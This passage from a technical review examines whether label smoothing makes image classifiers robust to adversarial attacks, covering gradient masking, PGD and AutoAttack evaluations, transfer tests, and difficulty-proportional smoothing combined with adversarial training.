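Switching to the margin loss alone changed almost nothing, so an evaluator who tried only that would have taken 74.10% as confirmation that the robustness was real. Fu and colleagues rank the starting point as most important, then the step size, then the loss. The comparison can't fully support this ranking because the attacks differ in several ways at once. For example, APGD took five times as many steps per run as ODI.

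### Why the gradient misleads the attack

Fu and colleagues explain the failure using a network with a single input value. An attack moves the input in the direction that lowers the true class's logit. They argue that smoothing spreads out the points where another class overtakes the true one. Fewer of these points then lie within the attack's budget, and the attack may move the input in a direction where none do.

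For example, suppose the original input is at 0 and the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction.

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class's logit | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong class's logit | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Logit gap | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving right from 0 narrows the gap, because the true class's logit falls faster than the wrong class's. PGD therefore moves right and gets stuck at a gap of 0.5. The adversarial example is at −2, but to reach it from 0, PGD would have to cross a region where the gap widens. A random starting point lands to the left of −1 a quarter of the time, and from there PGD follows the gradient to −2. Ten random starts reduce the chance of missing it to about 6%.

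The more convincing part of their account is that attacks move in the wrong direction. ODI found adversarial examples for nearly every image, which it could not have done if smoothing had left few boundary points within the perturbation budget.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer a related explanation. The margin loss has two terms, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. Smoothing encourages equal logits for all the wrong classes, which tends to shrink their gradients with respect to the image. The larger gradient of the true class then determines the direction of the attack. In the numerical example, an attack that only raised the wrong class's logit would move left from 0 and succeed.

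The margin decomposition attack from Ma and colleagues optimizes one of the margin loss's two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then switches to the full loss. It alternates between the two terms from one restart to the next. They trained two WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, one with hard targets and one with a smoothing parameter of 0.5. Smoothing raised accuracy from 26.41% to 48.09% under FGSM and from 0.00% to 10.86% under PGD, but both networks scored 0.00% under margin decomposition.

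Fu and colleagues think the imbalance explanation is too absolute, but acknowledge that they haven't found the cause themselves. The success of margin decomposition supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the attack also starts with steps 20 times as large as those of the PGD attack it beat.

### Other starting points and transferred examples

Papers often use "CW" to mean PGD with the margin loss, as in the 74.10% above. The original Carlini-Wagner attack also minimizes the size of the change, follows the gradient instead of only its sign, and can start from any image. Fu and colleagues ran the original attack with a limit of 140/255 on the Euclidean length of the change, so the following accuracies are not comparable with those at 8/255.

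| Starting point | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 37.83% | 43.14% | 52.73% |
| Black image | 8.49% | 42.12% | 51.29% |

Starting the attack from a black image lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 29 points and that of the other two networks by less than 1.5 points each. A further test used an attack that replaces each pixel value with an unbounded variable, so gradient descent can run without constraints while the image stays within the perturbation budget. Larger steps made this attack more effective against the smoothed network, whose accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose to 500. The adversarially trained networks reached their final accuracy sooner.

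The transfer test is the most damaging because it doesn't use the smoothed network's gradients. Fu and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained network and tested the other three networks on them.

| Attack on the ordinary network | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% | 86.11% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% | 87.90% |

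The TRADES figures exceed that network's 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they should be treated with caution. The result for smoothing is clear without them, because an attacker who had never seen the smoothed network could still fool it on about 92% of the images.

Summers and Dinneen had found much better transfer results, with their smoothed ResNet-18 keeping 66.7% accuracy at a similar budget. The two experiments used different networks and slightly different strengths. Smoothing therefore does not reliably provide good resistance to transferred examples.

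### Logit squeezing under 10,000 restarts

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired, unaltered training images. It used Gaussian noise in training for both methods, as Kannan and colleagues had proposed.

Mosbach and colleagues searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the best setting from many random starting points. They counted an image as correct only if the model still classified it correctly after every restart. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images. The perturbation budget is 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

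| Data and training | No attack | PGD, default settings | PGD, larger and more steps | Same, many restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
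| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50/255, each about two thirds of the perturbation budget, with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack took 400 steps of 4/255 with 100 restarts. Logit squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training by 11 points on CIFAR-10 under the default attack, but it was 5 points behind under the stronger one.

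A model trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy on MNIST under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, so a single run of such an attack can miss most of the adversarial examples too.

To see why restarts mattered, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images along two random directions. With logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, the surface was visibly distorted and could have many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck. They also recorded the attack's final loss from each of 10,000 starting points for single images. With ten classes, a loss above −ln 0.1, or 2.30, guarantees that the attack succeeded, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have more. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high.

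### The case for the defence

Shafahi and colleagues conceded that their CIFAR-10 network, trained with logit squeezing and noise, was less robust than an adversarially trained one against a 1,000-step PGD attack. But they argued that the network was better against transferred and one-step attacks, that its loss surface looked smooth, and that it was much faster to train.

Robustness to one-step attacks is weak evidence, because the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues also beat adversarial training under FGSM but scored 0.15% under ODI. For their transfer tests on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues built the examples on an adversarially trained network. Examples from an ordinary network would probably have been a harder test for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues used examples from an ordinary network in the transfer test that produced the sharp drop.

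The loss plots cover the first eight validation images, mostly along two random directions. Random changes affect the logit gap much less than an attack does, so the loss surface along random directions can look smooth even around an image that is easy to attack. Visible distortion, as in the plots of Mosbach and colleagues, is therefore much more informative than a smooth surface.

Shafahi and colleagues also checked that accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change pixels without limit. Accuracy was 14.48% at a budget of 50/255 and 0.00% at 255/255. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so this check detects only a badly broken attack.

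Label smoothing takes little extra computation, which is an advantage, and Fu and colleagues recommend it where someone needs a low level of defence quickly. Their transfer test makes this advice hard to accept, since even an attacker without access to the network would usually succeed.

None of these tests fully settles whether label smoothing with noise makes a classifier robust. Fu and colleagues trained without added noise, and Mosbach and colleagues combined noise with logit squeezing, not label smoothing. To support a claim that the combination is robust, it would have to be tested with the same search over step sizes and restarts.

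### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking was already common among published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed behaviour that should make an evaluator suspicious:

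- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with access;
- unlimited changes fail to bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

The table matches several of these signs, and others from later work, to results for smoothing and squeezing.

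| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats PGD | 67.17% under FGSM, 74.83% under 20-step PGD (Fu and colleagues) |
| Accuracy rises as the steps get smaller | 64.01% with steps of ε/5, 74.83% with steps of ε/10 (same network) |
| Transferred examples beat direct attacks | 8.15% under transferred PGD, 74.83% under direct PGD (same network) |
| The starting point changes the result | 39.0% with one start, 5.0% with 10,000 (Mosbach and colleagues) |
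| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps | 49.7% after 20 steps, 40.9% after 1,000 (Shafahi and colleagues) |
| A larger budget hardly helps the attack | 81.7% at ε = 0.2, 81.5% at ε = 0.4 (Goibert and Dohmatob's comparison of schemes) |

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a large difference between one-step and other attacks as a further sign of false robustness, but this sign is ambiguous. The hard-target network of Ma and colleagues scored 26.41% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD, as one would expect if the stronger attack simply works better.

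A defence can pass all of these checks and still fail. Ma and colleagues warn that tests for the usual kinds of masking don't detect imbalanced gradients.

### AutoAttack

The results above depend heavily on settings that the evaluator chooses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to remove most of those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

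- **APGD with cross-entropy** starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.
- **Targeted APGD** aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss, explained below.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary with a chosen wrong class.
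- **Square Attack** changes the image by random search, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

Targeted APGD uses a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simplest form, this is

DLR = −(z_t − z_w) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_t is the true class's logit, z_w is the strongest wrong one, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 2, 0 and −1 with the first class correct, the ratio is −3/5, or −0.6. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves it at −0.6, so a network can't weaken this loss by rescaling its outputs.

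The ratio also helps against smoothing because its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is close to zero when the wrong-class logits are nearly equal. The attack then starts by raising one wrong-class logit above the others, much as margin decomposition does in half of its restarts, instead of following the true class's gradient.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from published defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Two of the largest drops were for Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, defences that use smoothed labels alongside altered training images. These networks had accuracies of 64.42% and 71.40% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 37.29% and 37.54% under targeted APGD.

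Running one part of AutoAttack is therefore not enough. Fu and colleagues label a column of their results "AA", but they ran only APGD with cross-entropy. That attack was enough to break their network, but if a network had survived it, the label would have overstated how thoroughly the network had been tested.

### An evaluation procedure

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing defences but warn against following it mechanically. They recommend asking why a defence might stop existing attacks, then designing an attack that avoids that obstacle. For label smoothing, the likely obstacles are small steps, a single starting point and a dominant true-class gradient. The following procedure targets them.

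1. State the budget and how it measures change. Assume that the attacker has the weights and knows about the smoothing. Report accuracy on unaltered inputs.
2. Train a hard-target network and an adversarially trained network of the same design, and attack all three with the same code. The hard-target network should score close to zero at the usual budget.
3. Build adversarial examples on the hard-target network and try them on the smoothed one. This takes little computation and can reject a claim before the more expensive tests.
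4. Run PGD with several step sizes, including large ones, and with many random restarts. Keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
5. Repeat with the margin loss, aiming at each wrong class in turn. Include runs that begin by raising only the wrong class's logit.
6. Run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds on images where PGD fails, go back and improve the PGD attack.
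7. Run the complete AutoAttack.
8. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and plot the resulting accuracy over a range of budgets.

The per-image count in the last step can make a large difference to the measured accuracy. If one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 90, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 10%.

The attack code needs checking as well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result of any attack over a range of perturbation budgets, where 100% is a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Testing the attack on a network whose robustness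 is already known helps to detect this problem, because a faulty attack will usually overestimate that network's accuracy too.

### The accepted standard in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the de facto standard benchmark for image classifiers (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026), and RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks, uses it (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says that researchers normally report robust accuracy alongside accuracy on unaltered images, and stresses how sensitive such results are to the attack's settings.

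*Adversarial Frontiers* criticises the standard for testing at a single budget, because a defence can look strong at one budget and weak at another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. In the paper's own comparison, however, AutoAttack led to nearly the same conclusions as a simpler combination of FGSM and PGD.

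A defence can also exploit AutoAttack's fixed goal, which is a more serious limitation. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add extra "dummy" classes to the output. AutoAttack counts a success when a dummy class wins, although this does the defender no harm, so it never searches for a real error. Passing AutoAttack is therefore a minimum requirement, as Croce and Hein intended, and a new defence still needs testing with attacks designed specifically for it.

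No known study from 2025 or 2026 shows label smoothing alone keeping substantial robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test. The nearest recent claim comes from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who found an improvement in malware detection, but this is little evidence of how image classifiers would perform under AutoAttack.

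## Adding label smoothing to adversarial training

Adversarial training kept most of its robust accuracy under the strong attacks that broke label smoothing, so smoothing may still be worth adding to it. The evidence for combining them is better than for smoothing alone, but the gains are small. When every image gets the same α, robust accuracy usually rises by less than a point. Giving more smoothing to the images that are hardest to learn has added one to three points in most tests.

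### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that long training harms adversarially trained networks much more than ordinary ones. Robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while the loss on attacked training images keeps shrinking. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD in percent, converted from their error rates.

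| Data | Budget ε | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. (Their best figures are slightly inflated because they chose the checkpoint using the test set.) A fair test of smoothing should therefore use an early-stopped network as the baseline.

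Hard targets are a plausible cause of robust overfitting. An attack changes the image but not its label, so a bird picture that now partly resembles an airplane still has a target of 1 for "bird". With unlimited data this would do no harm, since the hard-target loss is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities. But a large network can memorize the labels of 50,000 images, which lowers the training loss. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes earlier work that attributed robust overfitting to this memorization, and other work that attributed it to noisy labels. Softer targets should help in both cases.

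### Where the smoothed target enters

The combined objective has two places for a label:

min over θ of the average of L(θ, x + δ*, q)

where δ* is the change within the budget that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, r)

The network learns from q, the smoothed target. The attack works against r, which can be either the hard target or the smoothed one. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, smoothed only q. In PyTorch, with `pgd` standing for any implementation of the attack, this is:

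```python
delta = pgd(model, x, labels, eps=8/255)    # the attack uses hard targets
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), labels, label_smoothing=0.1)
```

Smoothing r as well can send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class, "bird", a probability of 0.95. With a hard target, the gradient on the bird logit is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so an attack that raises the loss lowers that logit. At α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 and the gradient is +0.04, so the attack starts by raising the bird logit, which makes the image easier to classify. This happens whenever the network's confidence exceeds the smoothed target, so hard targets are the safer choice for the attack.

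TRADES has less room for smoothing, because only one part of its loss, the cross-entropy on the clean image, uses a label.

### Uniform smoothing

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested many training settings on CIFAR-10, including five smoothing strengths. They evaluated the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, so any gain from smoothing is in addition to the gain from early stopping. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255.

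| Strength | ResNet-18, no attack | PGD | AutoAttack | WideResNet, no attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 82.69 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 85.96 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 82.73 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 82.51 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 85.99 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 82.39 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 86.19 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

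Label smoothing with a strength of 0.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 0.8 points without reducing clean accuracy. On the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD kept rising until the strength reached 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2, so tuning against PGD alone would have led to too much smoothing. Pang and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and warn about gradient masking. They suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the confidence of networks that are only 80% to 85% accurate even on clean images.

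Other settings, such as weight decay, affected robustness more than label smoothing did. On the same WideResNet, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lifted accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Smoothing also helped less when combined with other changes. On a larger network with a smooth activation function, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.64% without smoothing, 53.66% with smoothing of 0.1 and 53.39% with 0.2. The effect of an untuned weight decay could easily hide the effect of smoothing or be mistaken for it.

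Gowal and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding label smoothing to adversarial training. They trained one set of networks on CIFAR-10 alone and another with 500,000 extra images. A separate classifier labeled the extra images, so some labels were wrong, and smoothing should have reduced the harm from those errors. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under a combination of AutoAttack's methods and MultiTargeted.

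| α | CIFAR-10 only | Extra images, smoothing the CIFAR-10 labels | Extra images, smoothing their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.80 | 58.41 | 58.41 |
| 0.01 | 50.65 | 58.86 | 57.97 |
| 0.02 | 51.13 | 58.46 | 57.98 |
| 0.05 | 50.91 | 58.34 | 57.65 |
| 0.1 | 50.26 | 58.66 | 57.72 |
| 0.2 | 51.25 | 58.89 | 58.10 |

Smoothing the CIFAR-10 labels made little difference, with no clear trend. Smoothing the labels of the extra images lowered robust accuracy at every strength, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, possibly because the extra images were those a classifier had scored highest for each class, so their labels may have contained few errors to correct. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and measured a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. Most of the differences in the table are too small to distinguish from that variation, and even the gains of Pang and colleagues are only about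 three times the standard deviation.

The limited evidence from ImageNet is consistent with this. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used label smoothing of 0.1 by default. Raising it to 0.2 improved a vision transformer's score by 0.2 points and lowered that of a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, by the same amount.

Soft targets from a teacher network, as used in knowledge distillation, have looked more promising. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with this approach. The original work combined distillation from a robust teacher with distillation from a second, ordinary teacher, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) later showed that distillation from the robust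 teacher alone can curb robust overfitting with the right settings.

### Hard examples and memorized labels

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues argue that uniform smoothing treats the wrong images. They trace robust overfitting to the images a network misclassifies most often during training.

Their argument starts with how an attack affects the loss. Suppose that in a two-class problem an easy image has a logit gap of 4 and a hard one has a gap of 1, and an attack lowers both gaps by 0.8. The pull of a one-hot target on the logit is 1 minus the probability of the true class. The attack raises this pull from 0.018 to 0.039 for the easy image and from 0.27 to 0.45 for the hard one. Adversarial training thus increases the influence of hard images far more than that of easy ones.

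Several experiments on CIFAR-10 support the claim that networks memorize these images without learning anything useful for robustness:

- After the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images rose while robust accuracy on test images fell. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed.
- A network adversarially trained on only the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, worse than guessing. One trained on the 10,000 easiest reached 39.6%. Under ordinary training, the two subsets gave almost equal clean accuracy, 77.6% and 78.5%.
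- Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered the final robust accuracy only from 46.1% to 45.7%. Removing those images raised it to 48.8%.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues used the 5,000 hardest images, which they had selected because networks kept getting them wrong. A network that trained on these images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one that never saw them scored 0%. Failure was to be expected on images chosen this way, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

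Removing hard images has a cost. Without the 10,000 hardest, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. The best number to remove also depends on the attack budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and smooth its label according to its difficulty, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS):

1. Train as usual for 90 of 110 epochs, and count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
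2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty s of 0 and the hardest has 1.
3. Set each image's target for the true class to 1 − (1 − λ)s, and share the rest equally among the wrong classes. Here λ is the true-class target of the hardest image.
4. Continue adversarial training with these targets through the cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105.

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, an image halfway up the difficulty scale gets 0.75 for its true class and 0.028 for each other class, which corresponds to α = 0.28. The hardest image has an α of 0.56, and the easiest keeps its one-hot target. AR-AdaLS also varies the smoothing strength by image, but it sorts images by how easily an attack changes their predicted class. Counting mistakes takes almost no extra computation.

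The paper also claims to prove that the best true-class target is proportional to how much robust information an image contains. But the expression it minimises is linear in each target, so the minimum sets each target to one of its limits, 0.5 or 1, rather than to a value in between. The proof favours softer targets for harder images, but the proportional rule is a heuristic that needs experimental support.

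### Results under PGD and a stronger attack

Lee and colleagues compared four versions of a WideResNet: the baseline, one trained without the hardest 10% of images, one with uniform smoothing and one with DPLS. On CIFAR-10 the two smoothed versions had nearly the same average smoothing strength, about α = 0.11, so they differed mainly in which images received it. Each cell gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD, then under adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a stronger attack that adapts its starting points and differs from standard AutoAttack.

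| Data and training | Baseline | Hard images removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 56.44 / 51.80 | 56.18 / 52.56 | 57.20 / 51.99 | 58.43 / 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 58.46 / 54.08 | 58.04 / 54.64 | 58.72 / 54.02 | 59.33 / 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 31.82 / 27.36 | 31.64 / 28.05 | 32.26 / 27.67 | 35.10 / 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 33.19 / 28.05 | 33.53 / 29.01 | 33.29 / 27.83 | 34.53 / 29.68 |
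| SVHN, ordinary | 52.88 / 35.20 | 55.52 / 40.87 | 66.20 / 38.44 | 76.53 / 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 59.14 / 47.46 | 60.27 / 47.79 | 59.65 / 46.37 | 59.40 / 49.05 |
| STL-10, ordinary | 36.49 / 33.12 | 35.27 / 33.15 | 35.66 / 32.05 | 38.27 / 34.75 |
| STL-10, TRADES | 36.27 / 33.16 | 37.39 / 34.91 | 37.89 / 33.99 | 39.94 / 36.06 |

Under A³, uniform smoothing did worse than the baseline in four of the eight rows. DPLS did better than the baseline in all eight. Its gains were between 1.1 and 2.9 points, except on SVHN with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of DPLS stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline.

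The next table shows how the strength affected the CIFAR-10 results. The average α is for ordinary adversarial training.

| λ | α of the hardest image | Average α | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, A³ | TRADES, no attack | TRADES, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 87.73 | 52.37 | 85.49 | 54.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 87.25 | 53.17 | 85.41 | 54.80 |
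| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 86.09 | 54.29 | 84.95 | 55.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 85.20 | 53.92 | 84.06 | 55.38 |

Smoothing with an average α of only 0.02 improved robustness more than uniform smoothing at α = 0.11, as long as the hard images received it. At λ = 0.1, the hardest image's target is uniform across classes and contains no information about its class, yet robust accuracy remained well above the baseline. Most of the improvement came by λ = 0.5, and clean accuracy fell faster beyond that.

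Much of the gain seems to come from reducing the influence of hard images, whether by smoothing their labels or by other means. When Lee and colleagues left the labels unsmoothed and gave hard images less weight in the loss, accuracy under A³ with ordinary adversarial training rose to 53.20%, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from DPLS. With TRADES, DPLS also reduces the weight of hard images in the penalty that compares clean and attacked predictions, so smoothing doesn't account for all of that gain either.

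DPLS also compared well with other remedies for robust overfitting. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, it reached 53.98% accuracy under A³, against 53.49% for distillation with weight averaging. Combining DPLS with weight averaging gave 55.91%. In a network trained with a million generated images, using DPLS to smooth only the labels of those images raised accuracy from 57.26% to 57.62%. Gowal and colleagues had found that smoothing the labels of extra images uniformly lowered accuracy, though both effects are small.

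### The SVHN discrepancy

On SVHN with ordinary adversarial training, uniform smoothing raised accuracy by 13.3 points under PGD but only 3.2 under the stronger A³ attack. DPLS raised it by 23.7 points under PGD and 6.8 under A³. Around three quarters of each apparent gain disappeared under the stronger attack, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Without smoothing, accuracy was already 17.7 points lower under A³ than under PGD. Uniform smoothing widened that gap to 27.8 points, and DPLS widened it to 34.5.

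Lee and colleagues noticed the problem and, on this dataset, smoothed only the outer loss and left the attack's labels hard. A difference remained, so a misdirected training attack can't fully explain it. They think the masking is peculiar to SVHN with this kind of training, since it did not appear elsewhere, and that the gain under A³ is real. That gain is less certain than the others, because smoothing makes PGD miss so many adversarial examples here that A³ may be missing some too.

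The CIFAR-10 gains have better support. DPLS raised accuracy from 51.93% to 54.07% under an attack that includes margin decomposition, which had reduced the accuracy of a network trained with smoothing alone to 0%. Under RayS, which uses only the predicted class, not gradients, accuracy rose from 61.13% to 62.14%.

Testing with PGD also produces the wrong ranking. With ordinary adversarial training, uniform smoothing did better than removing hard images on all four datasets under PGD, but worse on all four under A³.

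### Sharper targets for the weakest classes

Robust accuracy can differ widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, varied the smoothing by class to raise the lowest accuracies. They started with a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.22 for every class, then lowered α to 0.06 for the hard classes and raised it to 0.39 for the easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%.

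A two-class calculation shows why this works. Suppose the true-class target is 0.95 for the hard class and 0.65 for the easy class. If an image has probability r of belonging to the hard class, the best prediction for that class is 0.95r + 0.35(1 − r), which exceeds one half once r passes 0.25. The network therefore chooses the hard class on weaker evidence, which raises accuracy on that class and lowers it on the easy class.

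The full method uses distillation and adjusts the sharpness of the targets automatically. After each epoch, it lowers the teacher's temperature for classes with above-average error, which sharpens their targets, and raises it for the rest. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the worst class was 31.0%, against 25.5% for the distillation method it builds on. Average robust accuracy fell from 51.3% to 50.3%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, and the average again fell by about one point.

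DPLS gives harder images softer targets, which appears to contradict this advice, but the two have different aims. Zhao and colleagues shift decisions between classes, while Lee and colleagues try to stop the network from memorizing individual images. When combined with ordinary adversarial training, DPLS also raised accuracy under A³ by 3.5 points on the five harder CIFAR-10 classes and by 1.0 on the five easier ones. The two rules could in principle work together, with softer targets for hard images and a separate correction for weak classes, but neither study tests this.

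### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of soft targets differently. Some features, such as wheels, belong to more than one class. Wheels help a network tell automobiles and trucks from animals, but they also raise the truck logit on a picture of an automobile, and training with hard targets penalizes that increase. Wei and colleagues propose that a network learns shared features early in adversarial training and later discards them to lower its training loss, which makes it less robust on new images.

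To measure this, they multiply each last-layer feature by its weight for the true class and average the results over attacked images of that class. They compare the resulting lists of contributions, one per class, by cosine similarity and add up the positive values over all pairs of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. With distillation, the best and last checkpoints differed little. These measurements don't show that either decline causes the other.

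Their evidence for label smoothing itself comes from a small mathematical model with three classes. Each class has a feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. All the features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Working through the hard-target loss, the network stops using shared features once the budget exceeds

ε₀ = (μ − σ/√π)/2

but keeps using the class's own feature up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Shared features disappear sooner because the attacker can aim at whichever one happens to be weaker. Wei and colleagues prove that keeping them would improve robust accuracy, and that smoothing raises ε₀.

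The model makes uniform smoothing look better than real data would. Its smoothed loss directly rewards higher logits for the wrong classes, and only shared features can raise those logits. Every wrong class in the model also resembles the true class equally, so uniform targets lose no information about which classes are alike. In real data, a teacher's soft targets can preserve that information, so the theory supports them better than it supports uniform targets.

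### A recipe

1. Begin with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, tune the weight decay (0.0005 is a good starting value on CIFAR-10), and use early stopping on a separate validation set. Train several networks to see how much robust accuracy varies between runs.
2. Add uniform smoothing at α = 0.1 and then 0.2, in the outer loss only. If the gain is smaller than the variation between runs, leave it out.
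3. Count each training image's mistakes up to shortly before the first cut in the learning rate, then smooth in proportion to difficulty. Start with a true-class target of 0.9 for the hardest image and lower it towards 0.5 while robust accuracy improves and clean accuracy remains acceptable.
4. Measure robust accuracy for each class. If the worst class matters more than the average, give the weak classes sharper targets and the strong ones softer targets.
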